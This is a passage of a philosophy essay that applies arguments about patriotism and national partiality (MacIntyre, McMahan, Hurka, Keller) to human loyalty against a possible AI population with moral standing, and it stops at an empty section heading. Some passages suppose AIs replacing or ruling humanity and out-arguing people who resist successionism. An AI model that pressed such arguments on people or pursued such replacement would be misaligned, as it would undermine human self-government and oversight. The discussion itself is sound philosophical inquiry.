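# Patriotism and National Partiality as Models for Loyalty to Humankind

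## What partiality is, and how the question about humankind arises

In moral philosophy, partiality means giving more weight to some people's interests, because of one's relationship to them, than to the equal interests of others. Parents do this for their children and friends for their friends, and few people object. Patriotism is love of and loyalty to one's own country, with special concern for its good and its people. It extends the same kind of favour to millions of strangers, which more people object to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009), philosophers paid the subject little attention until the 1980s, when Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that patriotism is a central moral virtue drew a long series of replies.

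A similar dispute arises about humankind. A person can favour human beings, or humanity's future, because they are her own kind and not because she thinks them superior. This attitude, loyalty to humankind, resembles patriotism, with humankind in place of a country. Until recently, the only outsiders it could disadvantage were animals. The newer worry concerns an AI population, meaning a large number of AI systems that may be more capable than people and that are assumed, for the sake of argument, to have interests that count morally. Few of the philosophers who wrote about patriotism had AI in mind, so applying their arguments here requires inference, which can fail at several points.

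### The parent's reason

A woman can reach only one of two drowning children, her daughter or a child she does not know. Nearly everyone thinks she may save her daughter, and many would think something was wrong with her if she stopped to toss a coin. In his 1997 essay *The Limits of National Partiality*, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan adds that most people think a parent may save her own child even instead of two children she does not know.

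None of this implies that the daughter's life is worth more than another child's. A lifeguard on the same beach who is related to nobody in the water has a reason to save a child, and a reason to save two rather than one. These reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they hold for anyone, whatever their relations. The mother has them too, but she has a further reason to save the girl, who is her daughter. That reason is agent-relative, meaning that it holds only for people who stand in a certain relation. McMahan, who writes that "we are not all morally equidistant from one another," uses this distinction to show how partiality is compatible with the belief that all people have equal worth. Both a person's worth and her relation to the one acting bear on how she should be treated.

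Lange's survey *The Ethics of Partiality* distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. If partiality is only permitted, someone may give two units of happiness to an old friend rather than five to a stranger, but she does no wrong if she helps the stranger instead. Required partiality takes the form of associative duties, which people owe to someone because of a shared relationship or membership, not because of a promise or contract. A person who neglects such a duty wrongs the friend or child to whom she owes it. Associative duties require more of people than general duties do. For example, a father may have to risk his life for his own son when he would not have to for a stranger's son. They can also take precedence when a stranger's need is more urgent. Lange's list of those to whom people might owe such duties runs from children and parents, through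 colleagues and compatriots, to "even members of the same species as you."

Whether loyalty to humankind is a permission or a duty makes a large difference to how we judge someone who gives AIs and humans equal weight. She is closer to a traitor if humans have a duty to put humans first, but generous, or perhaps eccentric, if they are only permitted to.

### Higher status and closer ties

"Humans come first" can mean two different things. It can mean that human beings have a higher moral status than other beings, that is, a standing that comes from their own properties and that anyone must respect. Or it can mean that human beings matter more to us because they are ours. People easily move from one claim to the other because both support the same action in most practical cases.

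In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) asks what could justify treating human beings with severe cognitive impairments better than animals with comparable psychological capacities. T. M. Scanlon had offered two answers. One is that these human beings belong to a kind whose normal members can reason and respond to reasons. The other is that they are "of human born", and so related to the rest of us. To distinguish the two answers, McMahan supposes that Martians exist and can act morally. If the appeal to kinds succeeds, Martians too must give the impaired person the respect they owe to any other person. If only the appeal to relatedness succeeds, Martians have no such reason of their own. At most they should be considerate for the sake of the humans who care about that person, much as they should be considerate towards people's pets.

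McMahan rejects both of Scanlon's answers, but the test is useful even if he is wrong to do so. It also applies easily to AI, though McMahan does not apply it there. An ordinary adult has capacities that give her a high status on almost any view, and an AI able to act morally would have to respect that status. Human loyalty adds nothing to what the AI owes her, because it gives only other humans a reason to put her first. So anyone who hopes to persuade a powerful AI to favour humanity needs an argument about status, or about some relation between humans and the AI.

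Only the claim about closer ties resembles patriotism. A patriot usually thinks well of her country, but she need not think it the best. Simon Keller, a critic of patriotism whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, observes that if her loyalty depended only on a country's virtues, she would transfer it to a neighbouring country as soon as that country turned out to have more of them. By the same logic, someone who favoured human beings purely for their intelligence would have to favour AIs once they were more intelligent, whereas loyalty to humankind is supposed to persist even then.

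Ordinary opinion seems to contain at least some of this. *Humans First* reports six studies, with 2,217 participants, in which most people gave humans priority even over animals described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. So mental capacity is not the main reason for the preference, although participants did give more weight to individuals with more of it, other things equal. Because every respondent was human, the result leaves open whether they thought that being human confers a status or were siding with their own. Answers from non-humans, such as Martians, would help distinguish the two.

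### Country, nation and world

Writers often use "patriotism" and "nationalism" interchangeably, or call the moderate form patriotism and the unrestrained form nationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who draw the second distinction usually call their own side patriots and the other side nationalists. It proposes distinguishing the two by their object instead. Patriotism is directed at a country, and nationalism at a nation in the sense of a people with a common ancestry, history and culture. The two overlap where country and people roughly coincide. Cosmopolitanism, the view that every person is an equal unit of moral concern whatever their nation, opposes both kinds of partiality, at least in principle. Its oldest slogan is Diogenes' remark that he was a citizen of the world.

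Nationalists disagree about whom their principle covers. Some claim a privilege for their own nation alone and expect other peoples to give way, a position McMahan says is not worth discussing. He takes universalist nationalism seriously, the view that members of every nation may favour their fellow members. A Pole who accepts this view may put Poles first but must grant that Germans may put Germans first. McMahan allows that some universalists have no strong national attachment themselves but approve of it in others.

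Universalist nationalism is in one sense perfectly impartial, since the rule "each person should be loyal to his or her own nation" names no particular nation and favours none. But the conduct it permits is partial, because each person who follows it puts some people's interests above others'. McMahan, borrowing from Thomas Hill, calls these the formal and the substantive levels. He points out that formal impartiality does little to help the nationalist's case, because cosmopolitans have always objected to the conduct.

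The principle has an awkward consequence when applied to species. If humans may favour humans because they are their own kind, then members of any other kind whose interests count may presumably favour theirs, which would allow AIs to favour AIs. Someone who wants the permission for humans alone must either accept the one-sided view that McMahan sets aside or claim that humans have a higher status, which is no longer an appeal to loyalty. Neither McMahan nor the universalists he discusses draw this conclusion about AI. It also depends on AIs forming a "kind" in the relevant sense, which is open to doubt.

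Cosmopolitanism also becomes unstable. As long as human beings are the only persons anyone knows, devotion to humanity and equal concern for every person are nearly the same in practice. If some AIs were persons, the two would differ, and a citizen of the world would have to decide which she had meant. McMahan doubts that identifying with humanity could ever do for people what identifying with a nation does, partly because a sense of belonging may need outsiders as a contrast. AIs would provide that contrast, but they could also become targets of the hostility to outsiders that is much of his objection to nationalism.

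### From family to race

McMahan and Thomas Hurka, whose essay *The justification of national partiality* appeared in the same volume, both start by comparing favouring one's family with favouring one's race. Almost everyone thinks the first is permissible, and even a duty, and condemns the second. Opinion is less firm about the many relations in between. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* (Davis 2021) mentions colleagues, fellow union members, people in the same local community, and conationals. Defenders of nationalism tend to compare the nation to a family, while opponents tend to compare it to a race. McMahan thinks the nation is not closely analogous to either.

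Hurka asks which relations justify caring more about some people, and then how far those relations hold within families, races and nations. This procedure matters because strength of feeling is a poor guide to whether partiality is justified. McMahan cites experiments in which psychologists told people that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. Those people then favoured the other overestimators and thought less kindly of the underestimators, even when the classification was false. If believing they share a tendency to miscount dots can make people partial, then the warmth they feel towards humanity is not, on its own, evidence that the bond justifies it.

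McMahan's 1997 list of relations that elicit partiality ends with "the members of one's species", but he goes on to discuss nations without placing the species on this scale. Species membership has something in common with every point on the scale. As with a family, people don't choose it and can't resign from it. Like a nation, it joins people who will never meet. It is also a biological classification, which is why McMahan later put it close to race. Bernard Williams, who thought "Which side are you on?" a fair question to ask about humanity, considered species membership a far more respectable basis for partiality.

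McMahan himself draws the parallel between species and nation. In a passage from *The ethics of killing* about slaughterhouses and laboratories rather than AI, he compares how national solidarity can dull people to the suffering of foreigners with how human solidarity dulls them to the suffering of animals.

Whether partiality towards humankind is justified depends on what justifies partiality in general, and the literature offers three main justifications. One is the agent's own point of view: each person has her own life to lead, and morality must leave her room to give extra weight to what matters within it. Another is that partiality has good effects, since people may flourish more and look after one another better if they favour those close to them. The third is the relationship itself, so that being someone's mother is a reason to help him whether or not such partiality benefits anyone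 else.

McMahan justifies partiality within families mainly by the relationship itself. He finds the personal point of view too permissive, because a racist also cares more about some people than others, and he thinks that parents who justified their care by its efficiency would have misunderstood what they owe. Applied to humankind, the three grounds support different loyalties. An appeal to the agent's point of view would permit special concern for humanity in people who already have it, but would give others little reason to adopt it. An appeal to good effects has to count the effects on everyone with interests, including AIs if they have any. Only the relationship itself could give every human being a reason to favour humans regardless of her feelings or the overall effects, so the case for loyalty to humankind depends mostly on whether belonging to the same species is the right sort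 of relationship.

### Whether there is anyone on the other side

Partiality means giving some interests more weight than the equal interests of others. If no AI has interests that count, there are none to weigh against those of humans, and preferring a person to a machine needs no more defence than preferring a person to a car. People would still have to worry about what AI systems might do to them, but as a question of safety rather than partiality.

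If some AIs do have interests, they are in the position of C in Lange's example of what philosophers call the distributive objection. A, B and C owe one another the duties that everyone owes to everyone. Then A and B become close. They now do each other favours they might have done for C, C comes last whenever they cannot help everybody, and their new duties sometimes override what they owed C before. A and B, who already had the pleasure of the friendship, gain a further advantage at the expense of C, who had no part in it. Defenders of partiality reply that A and B now owe each other more without owing C any less. This reply is convincing about presents but much less so about lifeboats, where giving a seat to the person with the stronger claim can mean denying it to someone else.

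Whether any AI stands in C's position is unsettled. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, quotes their conclusion that researchers should by default treat AI as not conscious, and objects that they define intelligence so broadly that no experiment could count against their view. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is what matters. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, assumes that only a being with good or bad experiences has a welfare to protect, whereas *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several writers who think an AI could have well-being or moral standing without any experience. Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *AI and Consciousness* that societies will have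 to choose how to treat AI systems before they have adequate grounds for choosing.

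## MacIntyre: loyalty to the community that makes us moral

In *Is Patriotism A Virtue?*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, MacIntyre (1984) sets out an argument that people become and stay moral only as members of a particular community, so morality itself depends on loyalty to that community. Most defenders of patriotism instead start from morality and ask how much partiality it allows. If humankind were the right sort of community, the argument MacIntyre sets out would support loyalty to it far more strongly than an appeal to feelings or good effects would.

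### The patriot and the champion of an ideal

During the First World War, the German sociologist Max Weber held that Germany deserved support because its cause was the cause of culture. His French counterpart Émile Durkheim held that France deserved support because its cause was the cause of civilisation. MacIntyre does not count either attitude as patriotism, because both men cared primarily about an ideal and supported their country because it served that ideal. Their reasons would have been equally good for a Swede, whereas a patriot's reason for loyalty to France is agent-relative, meaning that only the French have it.

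Patriots care about their country's merits and achievements, and usually feel grateful for what it has given them, so patriotism isn't blind attachment either. But they value those merits as their own country's, and would not value identical ones elsewhere in the same way. MacIntyre compares this with marriage. A husband may mention his wife's good qualities and what she has done for him, but these only partly support his fidelity, because he values them as hers.

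This attitude conflicts with what MacIntyre calls liberal morality, which he finds in Kantians, utilitarians and social contract theorists. On that view, moral rules are those any rational person would accept under ideal conditions. They favour nobody's interests and no particular idea of how to live. Each person counts equally, and the moral standpoint is the same for everyone, whatever their place in society. Where someone was born therefore can't determine what they ought to do, whereas for a patriot it sometimes does.

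### Two kinds of conflict

Many liberals see no difficulty in people being devoted to their country, so long as they never break the rules of impartial morality on its behalf. MacIntyre reports that critics of this view find patriotism within those limits "emasculated". He thinks that in some of the most important situations patriotism either conflicts with impartial morality or amounts to a set of slogans.

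One such situation is a shortage of a resource that two communities both need to survive, such as farmland or fossil fuel. Impartial morality would require dividing it with equal weight for each person. A patriot has to try to secure it for her own community, and she must be willing to go to war if that community's survival is at stake.

Communities also clash over how to live. MacIntyre says that Scottish Gaels, Iroquois and Bedouin saw raiding their traditional enemies as essential to a good life, while the farmers and townspeople they raided thought it their duty to subdue the raiders and teach them peaceful work. An impartial judge would give equal weight to everyone's needs and beliefs, but a patriot on either side had to favor their own community.

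### How a community might make morality possible

The truth of a mathematical theorem, and your reason for accepting it, are the same whether you learned it from your mother or from a stranger. Liberals think of morality in the same way. MacIntyre sketches an opposing view, in which where a person learns morality, and from whom, affects both what it contains and why she should follow it.

The opposing view starts from the observation that everyone learns morality as the morality of a particular community. Many societies teach children to honour their parents, but they differ on what counts as honouring them, and even on what a father or a mother is. A liberal can grant this and reply that it describes only how people begin, and that a child becomes a genuine moral agent when she grasps the universal principles behind the local rules.

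MacIntyre answers on the patriots' behalf that the goods that justify the rules are local too. A person enjoys this particular social life, among these people. She might have enjoyed another just as much if she had grown up elsewhere, but her goods are the ones she finds here. Morality is also hard. People give in to temptation and lose sight of their responsibilities, and they manage to behave well largely because those around them expect it. MacIntyre adds that expecting a lot of someone is a form of respect, and that people may lose some of their capacity for morality if nobody expects anything of them.

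Suppose that a person can learn moral rules only in the form that some community gives them, that the goods of that community's life are what justify the rules, and that she remains a moral agent only with its members' support. Then she is unlikely to flourish as a moral agent without the community. Loyalty to it would be a precondition of morality, and it would make no sense to oppose the two, even when the community requires her to die for it. MacIntyre says that this conclusion depends on whether the suppositions are true, and that the argument itself gives no way to decide whether they are.

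Even if MacIntyre's premises are true, they may not support loyalty to a country. Stephen Nathanson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that people would owe their primary loyalty to whichever group gave them their moral understanding, which could be a family, a town or a religion. MacIntyre's later work gives this objection some support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he came to believe that healthy politics can exist only in small communities, larger than a family but smaller than a modern state.

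### The nation as a project

Liberals also object that if patriotic loyalty is unconditional, patriots must permanently exempt something from criticism, and that refusing to examine one's basic beliefs is irrational. MacIntyre accepts that patriots exempt something, but less than their critics suppose. Patriots can criticise the government, its policies and the whole system of power as harshly as they like. Their unconditional allegiance is to "the nation conceived as a project", which began in the past, gave its members a distinct moral and political identity, and now depends on them for its future. A person can be loyal to such a project before it has an independent state, as Garibaldi was to Italy, or after it has lost one, as Polish patriots were in the 1860s.

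The hardest case is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the failed attempt on Hitler's life in 1944. Trott worked inside Germany with a tiny conservative opposition that hoped to replace Hitler from within. He could have worked for Germany's defeat instead, but that would have destroyed the country that had come into being in 1871. Working from within meant he had to appear to support the regime. His loyalty therefore led him to strengthen his country's cause, as he intended, but also the Nazis, which he could not avoid. MacIntyre chooses this example because the overthrow of Nazi Germany is one of the few cases where people can say with confidence what was in the best interests of mankind.

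A patriot can reply that a community's own standards may condemn what its rulers do. For example, when Nazi anti-Semites encountered Jewish veterans who had won the Iron Cross, they had to repudiate a German standard of excellence. A patriot might also accept some universal moral law that limits her loyalty, as Christian patriots and believers in the Rights of Man have claimed to do. MacIntyre leaves open whether patriotism can be coherently combined with such a law. He concedes that neither reply removes the danger, because many patriots won't see that their nation's project has departed from morality, though some will.

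### Two dangers and no verdict

MacIntyre then makes the same charge against liberal morality. He argues that people understand their lives as stories within larger stories, such as those of a family, a farm or a country. Someone who does not see her life as part of her country's history will not know which of its crimes she must help to repair, or which benefits she should be grateful for. States also need soldiers who will risk their lives without first judging each war by an impartial standard. A society that had largely converted to liberal morality would therefore depend for its survival on young people who had rejected that morality.

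MacIntyre concludes that patriotism and liberal morality are both permanent sources of moral danger, patriotism because it puts ties to the nation beyond rational criticism, and liberal morality because it leaves social ties too open to dissolution by such criticism. "Each party is in fact in the right against the other," he writes, and he suggests that philosophers should ask whether the claims of both are false. The lecture does not declare patriotism a virtue, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as its conclusion. Lu (2020), in *How Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, says that MacIntyre "never quite answered" the question in the lecture's title.

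MacIntyre's sympathies are easier to detect. Birondo, in *Patriotism and Character*, quotes the philosopher Igor Primoratz's remark that anyone who knows MacIntyre's book *After Virtue* will take his neutrality "with a grain of salt". MacIntyre writes there in his own voice that loyalty to one's country and community "remains unalterably a central virtue", in a passage reprinted in Mars Hill Audio's *the problem with patriotism in secular democracies*. In the same passage, he separates that loyalty from obedience to the government and adds that people in advanced societies no longer have a country in the fullest sense.

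In the lecture, MacIntyre similarly says that patriotism is irrational towards a nation that has replaced its history with a largely fictitious one, or whose members have no real bond beyond mutual self-interest. He thinks all modern bureaucratic states tend towards the second condition, so his argument gives defenders of existing nations less support than they might expect. Elsewhere he compared the modern state's invitation to lay down one's life for it to "being asked to die for the telephone company". First Things' *States and Phone Companies* quotes the remark with approval.

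### Loyalty within limits

Nathanson and Marcia Baron both reject the choice between MacIntyre's two moralities. In *Patriotism and 'Liberal' Morality*, Baron argues that someone who accepts impersonal morality can consistently regard patriotism as a virtue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, her argument distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. In ordinary decisions, an American may put American interests first on certain matters and within limits. At the second level, she must decide impartially what those matters and limits are, and she must allow a Cuban to favor Cuban interests in the same way.

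Nathanson calls his version moderate patriotism. He points out that most of the Ten Commandments are universal in form, but one tells people to honour their own father and mother. A moderate patriot fights for her country only while its war is just, cares about foreigners too, and withdraws her support if the country fails to meet certain standards. In Trott's position, she could presumably have worked for Germany's defeat.

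Baron also poses a dilemma for MacIntyre, which Birondo sets out. If the patriot considers only her country's interests, her loyalty is not a virtue. If she weighs them against the interests of outsiders, she has already adopted the impartial standpoint that MacIntyre wanted to do without. Birondo thinks Aristotle's account of friendship offers a way out. A good person helps her friend before she helps a stranger, but she won't hire that friend over a better candidate, because she is just as well as loyal. Her loyalty also depends on her friend's character, and she may give him up if he becomes incurably wicked. A virtuous patriot can treat her country the same way without consulting an impartial judge. It is unclear how much this gains, since she already makes many of the judgments an impartial judge would make when she uses her sense of justice to decide whether a stranger's claim outweighs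 her friend's.

Primoratz has pointed out that the case for moderate patriotism also has a gap. Showing that a limited loyalty does no wrong does not show that it is a virtue, let alone a duty. A moderate loyalty to humankind would have the same weakness, and might be only permissible.

### Bad faith

Simon Keller's main objection to patriotism is that it makes people dishonest with themselves. *Against patriotism* (Keller, 2009) begins with his own behaviour as a supporter of the Geelong football team. When an umpire rules against Geelong, he will probably think the decision wrong, even though the umpire was close to the play and he was far away in the stands. When a fight breaks out, he is unlikely to think a Geelong player started it.

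*Patriotism Without Bad Faith* (Callan, 2011), a reply to Keller, clearly states how the argument applies to countries. A son can love his father without thinking him remarkable, so he needn't hide from his father's faults. A patriot likewise loves her country because it is hers, but Keller holds that patriotism also involves believing that the country has qualities that merit pride or reverence. The patriot therefore has a motive to find such qualities whether or not they exist, and to play down evidence against them. Keller calls her condition bad faith because she can't admit this motive to herself and remain a patriot.

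One of Keller's examples is Rian Malan, an Afrikaner journalist who cared deeply about South Africa while believing, in Keller's words, that its national project was "rotten to the core". Keller thinks it would be odd to call Malan a South African patriot. Dissidents who do count as patriots are no less prone to bad faith than other patriots, because a dissident who appeals to her country's true values needs the country to have those values.

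Callan answers that Keller has confused the country with the state. Malan condemned the apartheid regime, but he loved the land and admired many of its people. Zarah Ghahramani, whom the Iranian authorities imprisoned and tortured for her part in student politics, told herself in her cell that if she survived she would still have Iran. She meant a people and the tolerant country they might one day make. A patriot of this kind needs only a reasonable hope that her people can build just institutions, not a flattering view of the past, and the worth of their lives justifies her efforts.

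Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that a people can be separated so neatly from its state, because many unjust governments have popular support. She adds that clinging to hope in very hostile conditions can itself be bad faith. She thinks honest patriotism is possible but fragile. Her example, taken from Callan's own essay, is the poet Anthony Hecht, an American infantryman in the Second World War. Hecht saw men in his company machine-gun a group of German women and children who were carrying white flags, then listened to the men make excuses for it all day. His patriotism never recovered.

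Hecht's case seems to show that a patriot can accept what the evidence shows, even when it is unwelcome. The drawback of Callan's defence is that the worth of seventy million Iranian lives gives anyone a reason to want justice in Iran. It explains why Ghahramani's cause is good but not why it is especially hers, so the defence brings her patriotism closer to Durkheim's devotion to civilisation.

In Sardoč and Keller's 2023 interview *The trouble with patriotism*, Keller says that on the whole "the anti-patriots are winning". He recommends that patriotism, if it must exist, be ironic, so that a person can turn it off when matters become serious. Loyalty to humankind on those terms would lapse just when human and AI interests seriously conflicted.

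### Loyalty to humanity or to what is good in it

MacIntyre does not discuss loyalty to humankind or AI in the lecture, so applying it to either requires inference. His definition of patriotism excludes some of humanity's defenders. Suppose a woman opposes replacing humans with AIs because she believes that humans are conscious and AIs are not, or that only humans can reason about right and wrong. She is in the position of Weber and Durkheim, because she supports humanity as the champion of consciousness or reason, and a Martian could support it on the same grounds.

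Someone might defend humankind because humans are conscious. Someone loyal to humankind might value human consciousness just as highly, but because it is ours, and only her loyalty would survive the discovery that machines were conscious too. As long as nobody knows whether any AI is conscious, the two will agree about almost everything, and may not know themselves which kind of defender they are. MacIntyre noticed a similar confusion in Robespierre, who proclaimed that the Revolution had made France's cause identical with that of human rights. The word "humanity" makes the confusion easier, because it can mean either a species or a moral ideal.

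Keller's charge applies most clearly to people who think their loyalty requires humans to be superior. They have a motive to deny that an AI is conscious, clever or kind, whatever the evidence. People who favour human beings simply as their own kind are more like the son who loves his father, and can be honest about both humans and machines. Someone who thought our species had behaved abominably, and still wanted it to survive and do better, would be a counterpart to Malan, and it would seem strange to call her disloyal to humankind.

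### Humankind as a project

The idea of a project with a shared story applies fairly well to humankind. Human beings have a past that made them what they are, and people now alive can secure or throw away their future. Someone can be loyal to that project while despising every existing government. She doesn't need a world state, just as Garibaldi was loyal to Italy before there was an Italian state. She would inherit debts as well as benefits, including responsibility for what humans have done to one another and to animals.

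MacIntyre's account of the nation fits humankind imperfectly. He describes a nation as claiming political autonomy, and humanity has never had anyone to claim it from. A powerful AI population would change that, and could compete with humans for energy or disagree with them about how to live. MacIntyre also requires the shared history to be true. Much of human history consists of peoples fighting one another, so a history that presents them all as partners in a single enterprise could turn out to be largely fictitious.

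If humankind is a project, its loyal members could face Trott's predicament. For example, a brutal human dictatorship might be the only obstacle to rule by AIs, who would govern more justly but permanently end human self-government. Someone who followed Trott's example would plot against the dictator while helping the regime hold off the AIs, which would prolong the regime's crimes. This leaves open how much harm to outsiders loyalty can excuse.

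The danger that MacIntyre saw in liberal morality also has a counterpart in the case of loyalty to humankind. Successionists hold that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to replace humanity. People who treated every tie as open to impartial review might go along with this merely because they could not answer the arguments for it. AIs may become better at producing such arguments than people are at answering them.

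### Learning morality from humankind

MacIntyre's claim about moral formation applies poorly to humankind, because nobody learns morality from humankind at large. People learn it from parents, teachers and neighbours, and they find the goods that make it worthwhile mostly in the company of people they know. Because the argument directs loyalty towards smaller groups, Nathanson's objection is even stronger against loyalty to humankind than against loyalty to the nation. A defender could reply that all these communities consist of human beings, so anyone loyal to her own community must want humans to survive. That gives her a reason to resist human extinction, but no reason to favour a human stranger on another continent over an AI.

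MacIntyre's later book *Dependent Rational Animals* looks more promising. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues there that human beings are vulnerable animals who can learn to reason only with other people's help. This is true of the whole species, but he uses it to support local networks of giving and receiving, and he also emphasises how much humans have in common with dolphins and gorillas. Neither point makes the boundary around humankind especially important.

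The argument about formation may also be too broad. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models, which learn by predicting human writing, draw on the values that guided the writers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can form moral concepts without explicit moral instruction, but also evidence that this understanding is brittle. Models don't always judge particular cases by the principles they endorse, and they adapt their justifications to whoever seems to be asking.

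If a model gains some moral understanding in this way, the traditions that form people have also helped to form it. A language model learns from the writings of many peoples, so it may come closer than any human to having learned morality from humankind as a whole. It is less clear that a model enjoys any of the goods of human life, or that it needs the people around it to keep it honest.

If it did, MacIntyre's argument would give the AI a reason to be loyal to humankind. Lu starts from Thomas Aquinas's view that people owe patriotism to the "sources of our being", which would also give the AI a reason for loyalty, since AIs owe their existence to humans. But a shared moral formation would give humans no reason to put one another ahead of the AI.

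## Hurka and McMahan: partiality based on shared history

MacIntyre's patriot owes her loyalty to the community that made her a moral person. Hurka and McMahan, in their companion essays of 1997, look instead at what compatriots have done with and for one another. Hurka writes in *The justification of national partiality* that caring more about certain people is appropriate when one stands in certain special relations to them, and he proposes a shared history of a particular kind as the relevant relation. McMahan reaches a similar position by first arguing that the traits compatriots share could not require them to favour one another, then turning to their cooperation and to what the nation has given them.

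### Doing good together and suffering together

Hurka begins with how people respond to what others do and undergo. It is fitting to care about someone who does good or suffers, and to draw back from someone who does evil. Strangers can respond in these ways too, so these responses are not yet partial. Partiality becomes appropriate when people have done good or suffered together. Examples include a couple who have looked after each other for thirty years, two doctors who built up a clinic, although their patients gained more from it than they did, and two survivors of the same prison camp.

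A shared history of wrongdoing does not justify partiality. Suppose the camp's former guards meet for dinner every year. They may have spent as long together as the prisoners did and feel just as warmly towards one another. But they should be ashamed of their shared history, and their fondness makes it worse. An account based on feeling would have trouble explaining this. The shared-history account also explains why race is a weak basis for partiality, since most people of the same skin colour have never done anything together.

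How much partiality is appropriate depends on how closely people have interacted and how much good they have done together. Spouses interact closely and do a lot of good together. Most compatriots never meet, but the good they do together can be very large. When a country sets up a health service that treats everyone, for example, its voters, taxpayers and nurses all contribute. National partiality is therefore legitimate, but weaker than partiality within a family.

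It is hard to say how the two measures combine. If a large enough total could make up for any amount of distance, a citizen of China would owe her compatriots far more than an Icelander owes hers, simply because there are more Chinese people to benefit. Counting the good done per person avoids that result. Whether we count the total or the good per person makes little difference when comparing nations of similar size, but a great deal when the group is all of humankind.

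One might also ask why the past should matter at all. The philosopher Niko Kolodny later defended his own account of partiality based on shared history. Brewer-Davis objects that it does not explain why or how such a history matters, and that Kolodny therefore cannot defend his claims about which relationships call for partiality. Hurka has part of an answer, because he says what about the history calls for care. But a young nurse can admire the two doctors who built the clinic for the same good work, and it isn't obvious why each doctor should have a stronger reason than the nurse to care about the other. Brewer-Davis's own explanation is that shared history matters because the people who share it have influenced each other. That would distinguish the doctors from the nurse, because they may have influenced the nurse but the nurse did not influence them.

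### The people and their culture

Hurka also distinguishes nationalists' concern for the good of their compatriots from their concern for the survival of the nation's culture. A language can die out while the grandchildren of its last speakers live long, prosperous lives speaking another. Many nationalists would bitterly regret that loss, though someone who cared only about the good of her compatriots would have no reason to.

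McMahan cites Charles Taylor's observation that people normally want their culture to flourish long after their own deaths, and adds that outsiders can also appreciate its value. He compares cultures to biological species, which he thinks worth preserving both for their own sake and for what they add to diversity. These reasons hold for anyone, so they are not reasons of loyalty. A history of doing good together bears on how people should treat one another, but it does not show that their culture should outlive them.

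For humankind, concern for the people and concern for their culture have so far gone together, because human culture needed human beings to carry it on. AIs could separate the two. AIs might go on performing Bach and writing poems in Swahili after the last human had died, or they might keep billions of humans in comfort while human art and science came to an end. A person loyal to human beings would see the first outcome as a catastrophe, but someone who cared mainly about the culture might find it tolerable. A successionist who says that AIs would carry on what is best in humanity is appealing to concern for the culture.

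### Why shared traits are not enough

Nationalists often say they favour their compatriots because they share things such as a language, a religion or a set of values. McMahan grants that some similarities matter more than others. He thinks the bond between Star Trek fans is somewhat more significant than that between Chicago Bulls fans, because a taste for Star Trek says more about a person's character. A Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon support the Rockets. But he thinks neither bond is very significant, and that sharing evil values justifies no partiality at all.

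His main objection comes from an analysis of racism. Racists usually treat skin colour as a sign of superior character or intellect, rather than claiming that it matters in itself. But whatever virtue they pick, some members of the race lack it and a vast number of outsiders have it. So racists must favour people either for their skin colour, which the group shares but which plainly does not matter, or for a virtue that the group does not share.

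National character has the same defect in a milder form. Growing up in the same culture makes people somewhat alike, so nationality predicts character better than race does, but still only as a statistical tendency. People also learn to admire the character from the culture that produces it, which gives them a reason to distrust their admiration. And if the traits really are admirable, anyone anywhere has the same reason to favour the people who have them. McMahan concludes that a nation's virtues add nothing to the case for partiality within it, although a conspicuously unworthy group may lose any claim to its members' loyalty.

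Even if all members of a nation, and no one else, shared a trait, sharing it would not give them the duty to favour each other that nationalists defend. McMahan imagines two philosophers who value rational argument and are good at it. Perhaps they may favour each other a little, but they have no duty to. If the shared trait created such a duty, either philosopher could escape it by converting to mysticism.

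The argument applies to humankind with little change, though McMahan does not apply it that way in this essay. People who say that humans deserve loyalty because they reason, love or create are relying on traits that some humans lack and some AIs may turn out to have. Human ancestry does distinguish all humans from all AIs, but anyone who appeals to it has to explain why ancestry matters. Humans who conclude that typically human traits are the most valuable in the universe should also be a little suspicious of that conclusion, because they learned what to admire from other humans.

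McMahan and Hurka come closest to disagreeing over shared suffering. McMahan thinks that members of a persecuted race may favour one another because they share a fate as victims, not because they share a race. He says the same of deaf Americans, some of whom feel a solidarity as strong as any nation's. He thinks deafness itself matters as little morally as left-handedness, and that deaf people are united by their exclusion from much of American life. But he doubts that being fellow victims matters in itself, and thinks it matters because banding together helps them. Hurka thinks that having suffered together is itself a reason for partiality, and it would presumably remain one after the persecution had ended and the survivors no longer needed one another's help.

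### Fair play and gratitude

McMahan finds two sources of duty that do hold between compatriots. The first is fair play. Someone who voluntarily takes part in a cooperative scheme normally benefits from the others' contributions, and so owes it to them to do her share. Compatriots cooperate all the time in politics and the economy, and in maintaining a way of life and passing it on to their descendants.

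The second is gratitude. A nation gives its members the language they think in, much of the art and learning that shapes their understanding of the world, and many of the roads and institutions that make a decent life possible. McMahan regards the nation as a benefactor spanning many generations and thinks its members owe it something in return. They can owe this even if the nation is no better than its neighbours, just as people can owe gratitude to unexceptional parents. If the nation is worse than its neighbours, the way to show gratitude may be to improve it by borrowing from them.

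People owe this debt to the nation, and only indirectly to each other. A Dane who helps another Dane out of gratitude to Denmark does so because he is a member of the nation, and the nation flourishes when its members do. A mother, by contrast, does not help her son because it's good for the family. McMahan himself concludes that duties of loyalty within the nation are "not really associative obligations at all". They resemble the ordinary duty to repay those who have helped you, and a sense of shared identity is useful mainly because it encourages people to fulfill these duties.

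This makes national loyalty easier to justify but also less distinctive. Anyone who joins the scheme or receives the benefits has the same duties, whatever her ancestry. McMahan welcomes this because he dislikes the idea that blood and birth fix people's deepest allegiances outside the family, and he wants nations to be easier to enter and leave.

### The eradication of smallpox

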